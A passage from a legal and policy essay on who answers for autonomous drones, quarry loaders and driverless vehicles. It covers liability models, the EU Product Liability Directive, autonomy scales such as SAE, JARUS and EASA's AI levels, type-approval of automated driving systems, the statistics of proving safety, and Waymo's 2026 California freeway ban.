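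The FAA reasoned that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention for safe flight, as quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). According to DLA Piper (2025), many drone companies objected that coordinators who can only give high-level commands are no substitute for skilled pilots with direct control, and that the rule would ground existing operations that depend on such pilots. Their argument is weak when a collision is a few seconds away, but stronger for an unusual landing, where a pilot has time to use their skill.

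Companies would have to record each flight's route, altitudes and landing places, the staff assigned to it, and any mechanical problems. They would also have to report events such as a loss of control or more than $500 of damage to property. Manufacturers would keep their test data and set operating limits for each drone.

Part 108 would also move one duty to people outside the company. In some airspace, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA reopened consultation on this in January 2026. The White House has been reviewing the final rule since July, and the FAA missed its 7 December deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

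| Model | Who answers for the machine's conduct | What an individual still does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Commission, autonomous drones | The operating organisation | Tasks the organisation delegates, such as checks before take-off | Recommendations |
| Automated Vehicles Act | The self-driving entity, with a licensed operator if nobody on board can take over | May have to take over, but is largely immune while the car drives itself | Passed, with full implementation expected in late 2027 |
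| Part 108 | Mainly the company that holds the permit or certificate | Oversees flights and intervenes, or manages overall safety | Proposed, and overdue |

### What the EU would have to change

The EU could most easily adopt the Law Commission's list for drones, because the provision it would replace is in the EU's own Regulation 2019/947. The European Commission can amend that regulation after a vote by a committee of Member States, without new legislation from the Parliament and the Council. A compulsory flight recorder would probably also need technical requirements in the design regulation, 2019/945.

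Changing the law for machinery would take longer, because a duty on the quarry company would belong in the directive on work equipment, and the Parliament and the Council would have to amend it. They could make employers responsible for what driverless machines do, and require employers to name who sets each machine's boundary and to keep a record of alerts. This would also impose much of the AI Act's duty on deployers that machinery law did not take over. A Member State could do the same in national law without waiting for the directive to be amended.

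Traffic offences are national, so a Member State could give car users immunity on its own. EU vehicle approval law already holds manufacturers responsible for the vehicles they sell, but to copy the British scheme it would also have to make one company responsible for how each car drives throughout its life. The scheme's notices and fines would be easier to adopt than its criminal offences, because some Member States, including Germany, penalise companies through administrative fines instead of criminal law.

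### What a designer can foresee

Nawaz proposes bringing designers explicitly within the rules on drone oversight. The best argument for this is that designers have already determined most of what an overseer can do by the time the overseer starts work. They decide what the screen shows, what confidence level the software must reach before it brakes, and what the machine does when nobody responds. EU drone law nevertheless makes the operating organisation responsible for using a drone with suitable controls.

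"Designer" should mean a company here. An individual engineer who signed off the braking software might have written little of it, so naming that engineer would recreate the supervisor's problem. Companies may still dispute responsibility if one sells the loader and another trains its pedestrian detector. The British Act avoids such a dispute by making a single entity responsible. *Autonomy in Aviation*, from the standards organisation ASTM, explores sharing accountability between manufacturers and operators.

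The designer of a loader can calculate its stopping distance, measure its link delay and test how badly dust affects its sensors. The designer can also foresee from research on vigilance that a supervisor's attention will lapse on a quiet night, and can just as easily predict that some customers will give one supervisor too many loaders.

The designer cannot foresee where a particular quarry will put its canteen, or what a learning system will have learned after a year on site. Hartmann and colleagues' point about adaptive drones also applies here.

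A designer can limit harm without predicting each situation, though the objection is a good reason not to make designers answer for everything. The manufacturer cannot know which trailer will block the view at which corner, but it can make the loader slow down whenever its sensors' view ahead is shorter than its stopping distance.

The law could also require designers to publish the assumptions behind the design, such as that a supervisor has five seconds to respond and oversees no more than ten loaders. A quarry company that assigned 20 loaders to one person would then be responsible for exceeding the limit. But a manufacturer could write assumptions so strict that every real quarry breaks them. The manufacturer's duty to consider foreseeable misuse offers some protection, but an authority or notified body would still have to check that the assumptions were realistic.

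### The moral crumple zone

Without a clear duty on either company, the person nearest the machine tends to get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person protects the technology by absorbing the blame, despite having little control over it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A control room light went out, and the operators took this to mean that a valve had closed. It meant only that the system had signalled the valve to close, and the valve was stuck open. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the panel was misleading.

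A more difficult case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Investigators criticised both the driver's inattention and Uber's safety management. The driver bore some blame, since someone watching the road might have braked in time, but Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

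The quarry's supervisor could easily end up in the same position. Their name is on the duty roster, there is a stop button on the desk, and the log shows that they pressed it too late. It would be much fairer to the supervisor if the log also recorded when the alert arrived and what the screen showed. Part 108's flight records would name the staff on duty, so those records would need similar data about alerts.

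The law may still be right to name an individual in some cases. The Law Commission argues that making one person legally responsible for checks before a passenger flight promotes clarity, and therefore safety. The argument is convincing for checks, because the pilot can delay take-off until they are done.

### Who pays under the new Product Liability Directive

Compensation is a separate question from blame. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law, and Member States have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, so a loader sold in 2025 stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2030.

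The 1985 law already made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. The new directive makes this liability harder to escape when a machine depends on software:

- Software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured person may be able to claim from the company that made the pedestrian detector as well as from the loader's manufacturer.
- A manufacturer can be liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to provide updates needed for safety.
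- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible.
- Courts must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. They must also relax the burden of proof if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

As under the old law, a supervisor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective machine owes the injured person. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from others under national law. When a worker is hurt, an accident insurer often pays first and can then bring the claim in the worker's place.

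The directive does much less about bad operation. A quarry company that assigns one supervisor to 30 loaders is not liable under it, unless the company has substantially modified the loaders and so counts as their manufacturer. Only individuals can claim, and not for property used exclusively for work, so a crushed company lorry is not covered. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although Member States may restrict this defence. The European Commission proposed a companion directive in 2022 to ease claims based on fault in the use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

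The directive moves much of the cost of a badly designed machine to its manufacturer, and leaves national law to decide who pays for a badly run site. It does not stop a prosecutor from charging the supervisor or an employer from dismissing them.

### An accident with two seconds' warning

Suppose a loader sold in 2027 is travelling at 20 kilometres per hour when a worker steps out from behind a parked trailer, 11 metres ahead. The detector registers something but classes it as probable dust, so the loader alerts the supervisor instead of braking. Two seconds later it hits the worker and breaks her leg.

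With the link delay and braking rate from the earlier illustration, the supervisor had about half a second to notice the alert, understand it and press "stop". The average driver in the takeover experiments needed far longer. If the loader had braked by itself, it would have stopped after about 7 metres, with 4 metres to spare.

Investigators also learn that the company's shift manager had moved the route past the trailer a week earlier. The manufacturer's instructions required a clear view of 30 metres wherever people cross.

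Under **the organisational model**, the quarry company is responsible for the accident. The company chose the route and ignored the instructions, and it can't escape liability by blaming the supervisor. It can clear the crossing the same afternoon, but it can't change the software, so another quarry's loader could mistake a person for dust the next day.

**The designer model** holds the manufacturer responsible for designing the loader to send an alert when it should have braked. The manufacturer can correct every loader it has sold. It probably also breached a mandatory requirement of the Machinery Regulation by relying on the supervisor for an essential safety function. If so, a court would presume that the loader was defective. The worker could then claim full compensation from the manufacturer if the defect contributed to her injury, even though the company's choice of route also contributed.

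On these facts, the designer model deals better with the immediate cause. The result changes if the worker steps out only 5 metres ahead of the loader. The loader brakes at once but still hits her, because it needs 7 metres to stop. The detector has worked properly, and the most obvious failure is the company's decision to send the loader past a blind crossing, although the manufacturer might still have to explain why the loader did not slow down there.

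The law therefore needs both duties, with the manufacturer answering for the machine's response and the company for the route and the staffing. In neither version should the supervisor answer for failing to stop the loader. A statute could protect the supervisor by adapting the immunity that British law gives a user-in-charge. The supervisor would not be liable for failing to intervene when the warning was shorter than the response time the manufacturer had declared. If the declared time was five seconds, two seconds' warning would be too short. The supervisor would still be answerable if the screen had shown a warning about the blocked view for 20 minutes and they had the authority to stop the loader but left it running.

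## How the law measures autonomy

A rule that lets a machine run without a pilot, or protects a supervisor from blame, has to specify which machines it covers. Lawmakers can use a threshold that divides machines into two groups, such as autonomous and not autonomous, or a graded scale that allows different duties at each level.

The choice matters most for machines between the extremes. Suppose the quarry company's bridge drone follows a route programmed by an engineer but plots its own detours around obstacles such as cranes. A pilot in the office watches the flight and can redirect the drone. It is not obvious whether to call the drone as a whole automated or autonomous, because its route is automated and its detours are autonomous.

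### The all-or-nothing definition

The bridge drone's flight is not autonomous under EU drone law because its pilot can intervene. Nawaz (2024) calls the law's approach all-or-nothing and argues that it ignores the different levels of drone autonomy. Nawaz compares drone standards with definitions for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and autonomous ships, and concludes that the law should treat autonomy as a spectrum. This would match how drones work and avoid three problems the article attributes to the current definition.

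Regulatory lag occurs when law falls behind technology. If a software update let the bridge drone's pilot stop watching and wait for alerts, the pilot's job would change completely, but the flight's legal status would stay the same.

Nawaz also argues that the definition hinders better safety regulation. A regulator who wanted to require stronger alerts for pilots who no longer watch constantly would have no legal term for those flights. The lack of a term is inconvenient, but an aviation authority can already require such alerts as a condition of an individual authorisation.

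The third claim, that the definition is inconsistent with the EU's approach to AI, is weaker. The AI Act refers to levels of autonomy but does not list any. The two laws also use autonomy for different purposes, drone law to determine whether a flight has a pilot and the AI Act to determine which software counts as AI. In an article on how the two sets of rules interact, Scott (2024) finds that drone law deals with AI only indirectly, for example by permitting autonomous operations.

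In a 2022 talk, Nawaz also described a problem for drone traffic. If a traffic service had only the information that a flight was not autonomous, it could not predict whether the pilot would respond to a conflict in two seconds or twenty.

A threshold can depend on what the machine does by itself rather than on whether someone can intervene. The same talk quotes a British definition of an autonomous drone as one that does "everything for itself", using systems that evaluate data, choose an action and carry it out without human input. The bridge drone does all three when it avoids a crane but not when it follows its programmed route, so it probably does not meet this definition either.

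### Levels for cars and drones

The best-known graded scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and covers driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Mahler suggests that grades can apply to robots in general. In 2023, JARUS, the group behind the SORA risk assessment, published a scale for drones that uses the same numbers as SAE's but applies them to each function of the drone separately. The Law Commission (2024) sets out the JARUS scale in a consultation paper.

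| Level | Driving a car (SAE) | Performing one function of a drone (JARUS) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything, though the car may give warnings | A person does everything |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed | The machine supports the person, for example with information |
| 2 | The system does both, and the driver watches the road | The machine takes over part of the work, for example by suggesting how to avoid another aircraft |
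| 3 | The system drives, and the driver takes over on request | The machine performs the function, and a person monitors it and intervenes as required |
| 4 | The system drives in certain conditions and can reach a safe stop without help | The machine performs the function and alerts a person, who need not monitor it |
| 5 | The system drives anywhere a person could | The machine performs the function, and nobody can intervene in real time |

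On the driving scale, the driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3, because at Level 3 the driver no longer has to watch the road. The assistance systems under UN Regulation 171 are roughly Level 2, and the automated lane keeping under Regulation 157 is Level 3. Level 4 differs from Level 5 only in where and when the system can drive. A shuttle that needs no driver on one approved route and a taxi that needs none in a whole city are both at Level 4.

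### EASA's levels for AI in aviation

EASA has a separate scale for AI, based on how much authority a person hands over to the system. The table combines the four levels from a conference paper EASA (2026) presented in September with the sub-levels from its 2024 guidance.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
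| 1A | Improves the information a person receives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between actions | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Carries out decisions automatically under a person's direction | Can check every decision and override every action |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with a person | Supervises and can intervene in every action |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Intervenes when an alert makes it necessary |
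| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

EASA's 2024 guidance, a concept paper, covers only Levels 1 and 2 in detail. EASA (2026) has since proposed a new issue that also explores Level 3, and took comments on it until 12 August. None of this guidance is binding. Formal rulemaking began in November 2025 with a proposal for detailed specifications. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), however, the proposal prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2 only.

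*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposed issue, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only after an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors instead of a person. EASA reportedly intends both kinds to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. It is hard to see how delegated oversight could do so, because Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system. However, EASA has some leeway, because lawmakers only have to take Article 14 into account in aviation.

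EASA also classifies systems differently from JARUS. An applicant assesses the whole task that a person shares with the AI. EASA warns against splitting the system into small functions, which could produce too high a level. If several levels apply to the shared task, the highest one counts, and it stays the same throughout the flight. An applicant in doubt must assume the higher level.

### "Varying levels of autonomy"

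The AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The Machinery Regulation uses the same phrase for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. Neither law specifies how many levels there are or how to tell them apart.

Mahler explains that the Machinery Regulation avoids the term "AI" and refers instead to autonomy and self-learning, which should be easy to understand from a technical perspective. This is more true of self-learning than of autonomy. An engineer can check whether a control system changes with experience, but two engineers could agree on everything a loader does and still place it at different levels of autonomy.

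The phrase is more useful for including systems than for measuring their autonomy. It prevents a company from arguing that its software is not AI because a person still approves some of the results. But a legislator could not use it to require, for example, a second supervisor above a certain level of autonomy.

### One drone on every scale

The bridge drone gets different answers from these measures, and some of the answers change if the company removes the pilot's ability to intervene.

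| Measure | The pilot watches and can redirect the drone | Nobody can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| EU drone law | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| JARUS levels | Following the route: 3. Avoiding obstacles: 3, or 5 if the drone must swerve too fast for the pilot to react | 5 for both |
| Driving levels, by analogy | 2 | 4, if the drone can always end the flight safely by itself |
| EASA's AI levels | 2A or 2B if the drone uses machine learning to avoid obstacles | 3B if it uses machine learning |
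| AI Act | An AI system if its software infers what to do, but not if it only executes rules that people wrote | The same |
| Machinery Regulation, if the same software steered a loader | The rules on self-evolving control systems apply only if it has self-evolving behaviour | The same |

The drone's avoidance function may belong at Level 5 on the JARUS scale, even though in law the flight has a remote pilot and is not autonomous. Suppose the drone is flying at 15 metres per second and detects a cable 30 metres ahead. It has two seconds to swerve, less than the drivers in the takeover experiments needed on average just to start steering or braking. JARUS includes cases in which a person cannot intervene because of "practical limitations", which seem to cover this one.

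That manoeuvre would not necessarily put the drone at Level 3 on EASA's scale. If the pilot's task is to supervise the inspection but not each swerve, the swerve should not determine the level, and the drone is at Level 2. The sub-level is debatable. The pilot can override the drone's course, which suggests 2A, but the drone chooses detours without the pilot's approval, which suggests 2B. The rule for doubtful cases points to 2B.

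The answer also depends on how engineers wrote the software. If the drone avoids the crane with a conventional program that measures distances and turns left or right by fixed rules, it has no AI level, even if it flies without a pilot. The proposed issue would extend the guidance to symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge, but according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it would still exclude programs in which a person wrote every rule.

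A statute that referred to "Level 3" without naming the scale would be dangerous, because the human's role at that level differs between scales. On the JARUS scale, a person must monitor a Level 3 function. On the driving scale, the person may look away but must take over on request. On EASA's scale, there may be nobody to take over. On a fourth scale, in RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, a Level 3 drone notifies the pilot when it needs help, but the pilot is still expected to stay alert.

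### Autonomy is not capability

All the graded scales describe who does which task. They do not measure how reliably the machine does it.

Suppose two drones each fly past a crane a thousand times. The first has a pilot who watches and can intervene, but its software avoids the crane without the pilot's help 999 times. The second has no pilot and hits the crane 50 times. The second drone ranks higher on every autonomy scale that applies to it, although its software fails 50 times as often.

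A company could raise its drone's autonomy level by removing the receiver for the pilot's commands. The flight would then be autonomous under EU law, and the drone would reach Level 5 on the JARUS scale. But the software would be no better at avoiding obstacles, and nobody could correct its mistakes.

Simple machines can also be very reliable. A drone that follows a fixed line through a fenced corridor, and lands if anything blocks its path, makes almost no decisions. It may be much safer than a drone that plans detours, because engineers can test nearly everything it could do. In an interview published by the University of Oslo, Nawaz says the word "autonomous" gives the impression of an advanced drone, even when the drone only follows a program without human involvement.

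Operating conditions can also change a machine's reliability without changing its level. For example, fog might make the bridge drone miss half the cables it would detect on a clear day.

EASA's conference paper treats human oversight as a separate theme from AI assurance, which is the evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. Under the 2024 guidance, the applicant separately determines the system's AI level and an assurance level that reflects how critical the system is to safety. The two levels together determine how much the applicant has to prove. EASA said it would at first accept no machine learning in the most critical functions, whatever the AI level, because it had too little experience with the methods for checking such systems.

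The level is still useful for deciding what evidence to request. For a car at Level 2, a regulator needs to know whether drivers notice when the system makes a mistake. At Level 4, no driver will correct the mistake, so the manufacturer has to show that the car can handle it without one. But the manufacturer's choice of level does not show that the car meets either requirement.

### Keeping the threshold or adopting grades

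The argument for a threshold is that it gives legal certainty. The quarry company must know before take-off whether it has to designate a pilot, and a court must know after a crash who had a pilot's duties. Both can usually find out by checking whether anyone had working controls. A six-level scale has five boundaries to dispute, and according to RoboticLab, the levels have already become "the object of regulatory and legal battles".

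The Law Commission (2025) would keep the current dividing line for drones, but its term "highly automated" is an example of the alternative. The term covers functions beyond what is now common in aviation, and the Commission acknowledges that it has no legal definition. The term is adequate for discussing future technology, but a company could not safely plan its staffing around it, because what is common changes every year.

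The threshold is less clear in borderline cases, however, such as when a pilot can redirect a drone on most of its route but not during a two-second swerve to avoid a collision. The swerve presumably does not make the flight autonomous, because otherwise any drone with a fast collision-avoidance system would sometimes fly autonomously.

Grades of autonomy suit the way companies increasingly use drones. PRIO's *Where is civilian drone research going?* describes delivery companies where each person supervises several semi-autonomous drones, and predicts no clear point at which drones become fully autonomous. If that is right, most of the machines the law deals with will be partly autonomous for years, and a threshold would put nearly all of them in the same group.

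The right amount of human involvement can also differ within one system, and a single label for the whole system would hide that difference. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four kinds of oversight for AI in infrastructure such as power grids, and recommends that systems switch between them or use several at once. Software may balance the load on a grid without anyone's approval, because a person would be too slow to prevent a cascading failure. A person should approve the steps that restore service after a power cut, since a mistake could do serious harm and there is time to check.

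But grades also give companies a reason to choose the label with the fewest duties. If duties increased once a pilot no longer had to watch, a drone maker could write in its manual that the pilot must watch at all times, even if it knew that customers would assign ten drones to each pilot. EASA's rule that doubtful cases go to the higher level would help, provided the authority looked at how people used the drone as well as at the manual.

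Nawaz is right that the law needs grades, but they should add to the yes-or-no threshold, not replace it. Someone has to be responsible at every moment of a flight, and the threshold is better for identifying that person or company. Grades are better for setting requirements for training, alerts and design, and they should apply to each function, as the JARUS levels do. The bridge drone would then still have a pilot, who would be responsible for calling it back if an air ambulance approached. Its designer would have to show that it can avoid a cable without the pilot's help, because no pilot could react in two seconds.

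## Approving the machine's capability instead of regulating each operation

A law that relaxes human duties has to consider how well the machine performs, because a highly autonomous drone can still hit one crane in twenty. Capability-based regulation does this by setting duties according to what a machine has been shown able to do safely. The EU's most developed example is the type-approval of driverless road vehicles, in which an authority in one Member State examines a design and the manufacturer may then sell vehicles built to it across the EU.

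Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 sets the framework for vehicle safety and lets the European Commission write the technical rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains those rules. It covers "automated driving systems", the hardware and software that do all the driving, in vehicles that work in a predefined area, follow a fixed route or park themselves.

### From operating conditions to required behaviour

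Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a driverless shuttle that runs between a railway station and a business park. The manufacturer first chooses and declares the operating conditions, such as one mapped route, a top speed of 50 kilometres per hour, daylight and no snow. The shuttle has to recognise these limits by itself. If snow starts to fall, it must stop in the safest place possible and warn its remote operator, if it has one.

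Within its operating conditions, the shuttle must obey local traffic rules and respond to roadworks, police officers and emergency vehicles, among other things. Some requirements are numerical. If a cyclist who was already visible swerves into its lane, the shuttle must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v/2β + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β is the braking rate, ρ is the time the system takes to start braking and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation assumes 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 kilometres per hour, the result is 1.41 seconds. That is too short for a remote supervisor to help, so the shuttle has to meet this requirement by itself.

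The regulation is less strict when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, requiring the shuttle only to slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact. A shuttle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour could hit somebody at 30 and still meet this requirement.

The regulation imposes no general duty of human oversight. A "remote intervention operator" is part of the system only if the manufacturer's safety plan includes one. The operator may stop the shuttle, confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while stationary, or instruct it to move to a better stopping place at up to 6 kilometres per hour, but may not drive it. The authority must test some critical situations, and the regulation gives the operator's absence as an example. The Machinery Regulation, by contrast, requires an active link to a supervisor but leaves it unclear whether anyone has to be at the other end.

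### Tests, the safety case and the audit

The authority carries out or witnesses tests on a track and on public roads. A dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 kilometres per hour and a dummy cyclist at 15. Other tests check that the shuttle does not brake hard for a small branch and that it can cope with roadworks marked by signs and cones. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, distance and road shape, so the manufacturer can't prepare for just one version of a test. Simulation can support an approval but can't replace these physical tests.

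No set of tests can include everything the shuttle will meet, so the manufacturer must also explain in writing why it is safe. Engineers call this explanation a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For the station forecourt, they might be:

- **Claim:** the shuttle will not hit people who cross in front of it.
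- **Argument:** it slows to 20 kilometres per hour there, and can stop within the distance at which its sensors reliably detect a person.
- **Evidence:** brake tests, sensor measurements and simulated crossings.

An assessor could then ask whether anyone took the sensor measurements with a low winter sun behind the pedestrians.

The manufacturer also proposes how much risk is acceptable, but the shuttle must not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant type of situation. A shuttle that performs well on average but is more dangerous than manually driven vehicles at roadworks would therefore not meet the requirement.

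The authority also audits the company's safety management system, which includes how it trains staff, checks suppliers and corrects faults. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the company does not address immediately.

A safety case can cover hazards that no standard test includes. Its weakness is that the company with the most to gain writes it, and the authority verifies it through spot checks. If neither the company nor the assessor thinks of a hazard, the safety case can look complete without it.

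If the shuttle passes, its certificate records the operating conditions and the software version. It also lists the areas where the manufacturer has declared that the shuttle follows local traffic rules. The manufacturer remains responsible for the safety of the system for as long as it is available on the vehicle.

### Monitoring after approval

Once the shuttles are in service, the manufacturer must report some events without delay, including crashes in which someone needs medical help. It has a month to report that a shuttle drove outside its operating conditions or failed to reach a safe stop when it needed to. It must also show in a yearly report that the shuttles are performing in line with the original assessment.

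Each shuttle also records requests to the remote operator and input from the operator, much as a car under UN Regulation 157 records its interactions with the driver.

### What changed in 2026

Manufacturers cannot yet sell driverless shuttles in unlimited numbers, because the EU exempts these vehicles from some other approval rules only if new registrations of each type stay within 1,500 a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* took a first step towards lifting the limit by adding requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The car may travel at no more than 30 kilometres per hour while parking.

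The manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting the new parking requirements, even if another company runs the system. Its operating manual must define every role needed for safe operation, designate the people responsible and include a process for assessing planned changes to the operating conditions. A similar rule for machinery would help determine who redraws the quarry loader's boundary after a blast.

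The UN has also written rules for automated driving systems in general. WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, adopted them on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the usual six-month period for objections began only with a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption. A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries that do not use type-approval, such as the United States.

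According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global technical regulation does not set a single performance figure.

The UN rules require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and drowsy drivers. It is also harder to measure, since crash statistics rarely separate careful drivers from the rest. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, with no preferred method. This flexibility could lead two companies to meet quite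 different standards.

The international motoring federation's statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026) sensibly describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation" of the technology. The European Commission has explained that UN regulations can become approval requirements in the EU or alternatives to EU rules. The EU's 2022 regulation therefore does not lapse automatically when the UN regulation takes effect.

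### How many hours prove that a machine is safe?

The simplest evidence of capability is a long record without failures. Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). If a machine has run without failure for long enough that this probability is only 5 per cent, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below r. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives

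T = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r

To show a rate below one failure per million hours, a company would therefore need about 3 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 loaders, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 15 years to reach that total. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or almost 24 years.

The numbers are even larger for deaths. The EU's 2022 regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours as an indicative acceptance level for new systems. Demonstrating that level would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles, each running 2,000 hours a year, would need ten years, or four if the manufacturer added another 1,500 at the start of each following year.

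The calculation also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its driving conditions change in important ways. Strictly, a major software update restarts the count, and hours driven on dry roads are little evidence of how the vehicle will drive in snow. A manufacturer can't realistically prove such low rates through test driving alone before its first sale, so it needs other evidence.

Simulation can create situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. In one night, a computer could send 10,000 virtual pedestrians out from behind a parked trailer, at different speeds and in different light. But these runs include only situations that somebody programmed. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) also describes a "reality gap", in which systems trained in simulation often behave differently in the physical world. The 2022 regulation therefore requires manufacturers to compare simulations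 with physical tests, estimate the uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary. Simulation is good at finding weaknesses, but simulated hours can't replace real ones in the formula.

**Component tests** can shorten the proof by dividing it into parts. Suppose the loader can hit someone only if its main detector misses them and a separate backup also fails. If the detector misses nobody in 3,000 hours, the company can show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one person per 1,000 hours. If the backup works in all 3,000 trials, the company can show that the backup fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the two fail independently, the company can be about 90 per cent confident that the loader hits fewer than one person per million hours. The 100 loaders could complete the detector's hours in less than a week instead of 15 years.

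The saving depends on the two systems failing independently. If thick dust blinds both once every 100,000 hours, the true failure rate is at least ten times the target, and a 3,000-hour test would have only about a 3 per cent chance of catching such an event.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Most manufacturers lack a record like Waymo's. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo adjusted the human figure for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

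This is strong evidence because injury crashes are fairly common. By the same formula, a fleet with no injury crashes would need only about 800,000 miles to show that its rate was below the human one. Deaths are much rarer. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's total is about 13.6 million hours, less than half of what the EU's indicative level would require even with no deaths.

Independent researchers reached a similar result with older data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68 per cent. It ranged from 35 per cent in San Francisco to 76 per cent in Phoenix, except in Austin, where the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, based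 on a small sample.

The researchers could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because those companies do not publish their mileage. The EU's 2022 regulation addresses this by calling for yearly data per hour or kilometre driven.

The comparison does not directly show that Waymo's cars are safer than a competent and careful driver, because the human benchmark includes impaired and inattentive drivers. The benchmark also excludes freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the data come only from urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

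On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. Waymo said that the incident involved no injuries or collisions. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

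Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It later resumed the rides. Before letting Waymo's driverless cars back on freeways, the department wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

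The ban is consistent with the crash record, because a car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics, even though it could have killed a road worker. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated", and they may have been rare for the distance driven. But they continued after the company had tried to correct them, which justified the restriction. The department also still allowed the cars on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest.

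The EU's approval tests might not have found this weakness. If a system mishandled one closure in 500, ten tests with signs and cones would have about a 2 per cent chance of revealing the fault. The manufacturer would need about 1,500 closures without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below one in 500.

Reporting might be slow too. If the approved operating conditions excluded closures, the manufacturer would have a month to report an incursion. If they included closures and nobody was hurt, the authority might not learn of the incursion until the yearly report. The Commission could fix this by requiring manufacturers to report entry into closed work zones within a month.

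### Replacing rules, adding to them or earning relief

There are three ways in which capability approval could change the "operation-centric" approach of drone law that Nawaz wants lawmakers to revisit:

- **Replacement:** an approved machine may work wherever its operating conditions are met, and no separate operational rules apply.
- **Addition:** the machine needs approval, and all the operational rules still apply.
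- **Relief:** approval exempts the machine's user from particular operational rules, if the machine has been shown to do what those rules are meant to achieve.

Place-dependent risk is the strongest objection to replacement. A machine can detect rain or fog and stop, but it can't easily detect that a festival will put 5,000 people under its flight path this afternoon, or that a parked trailer now hides a crossing. Limiting an approval to one fixed place would bring back much of the local regulation that replacement is supposed to remove. Addition avoids this problem because it keeps the local rules, and relief works if it covers only risks the machine can handle by itself.

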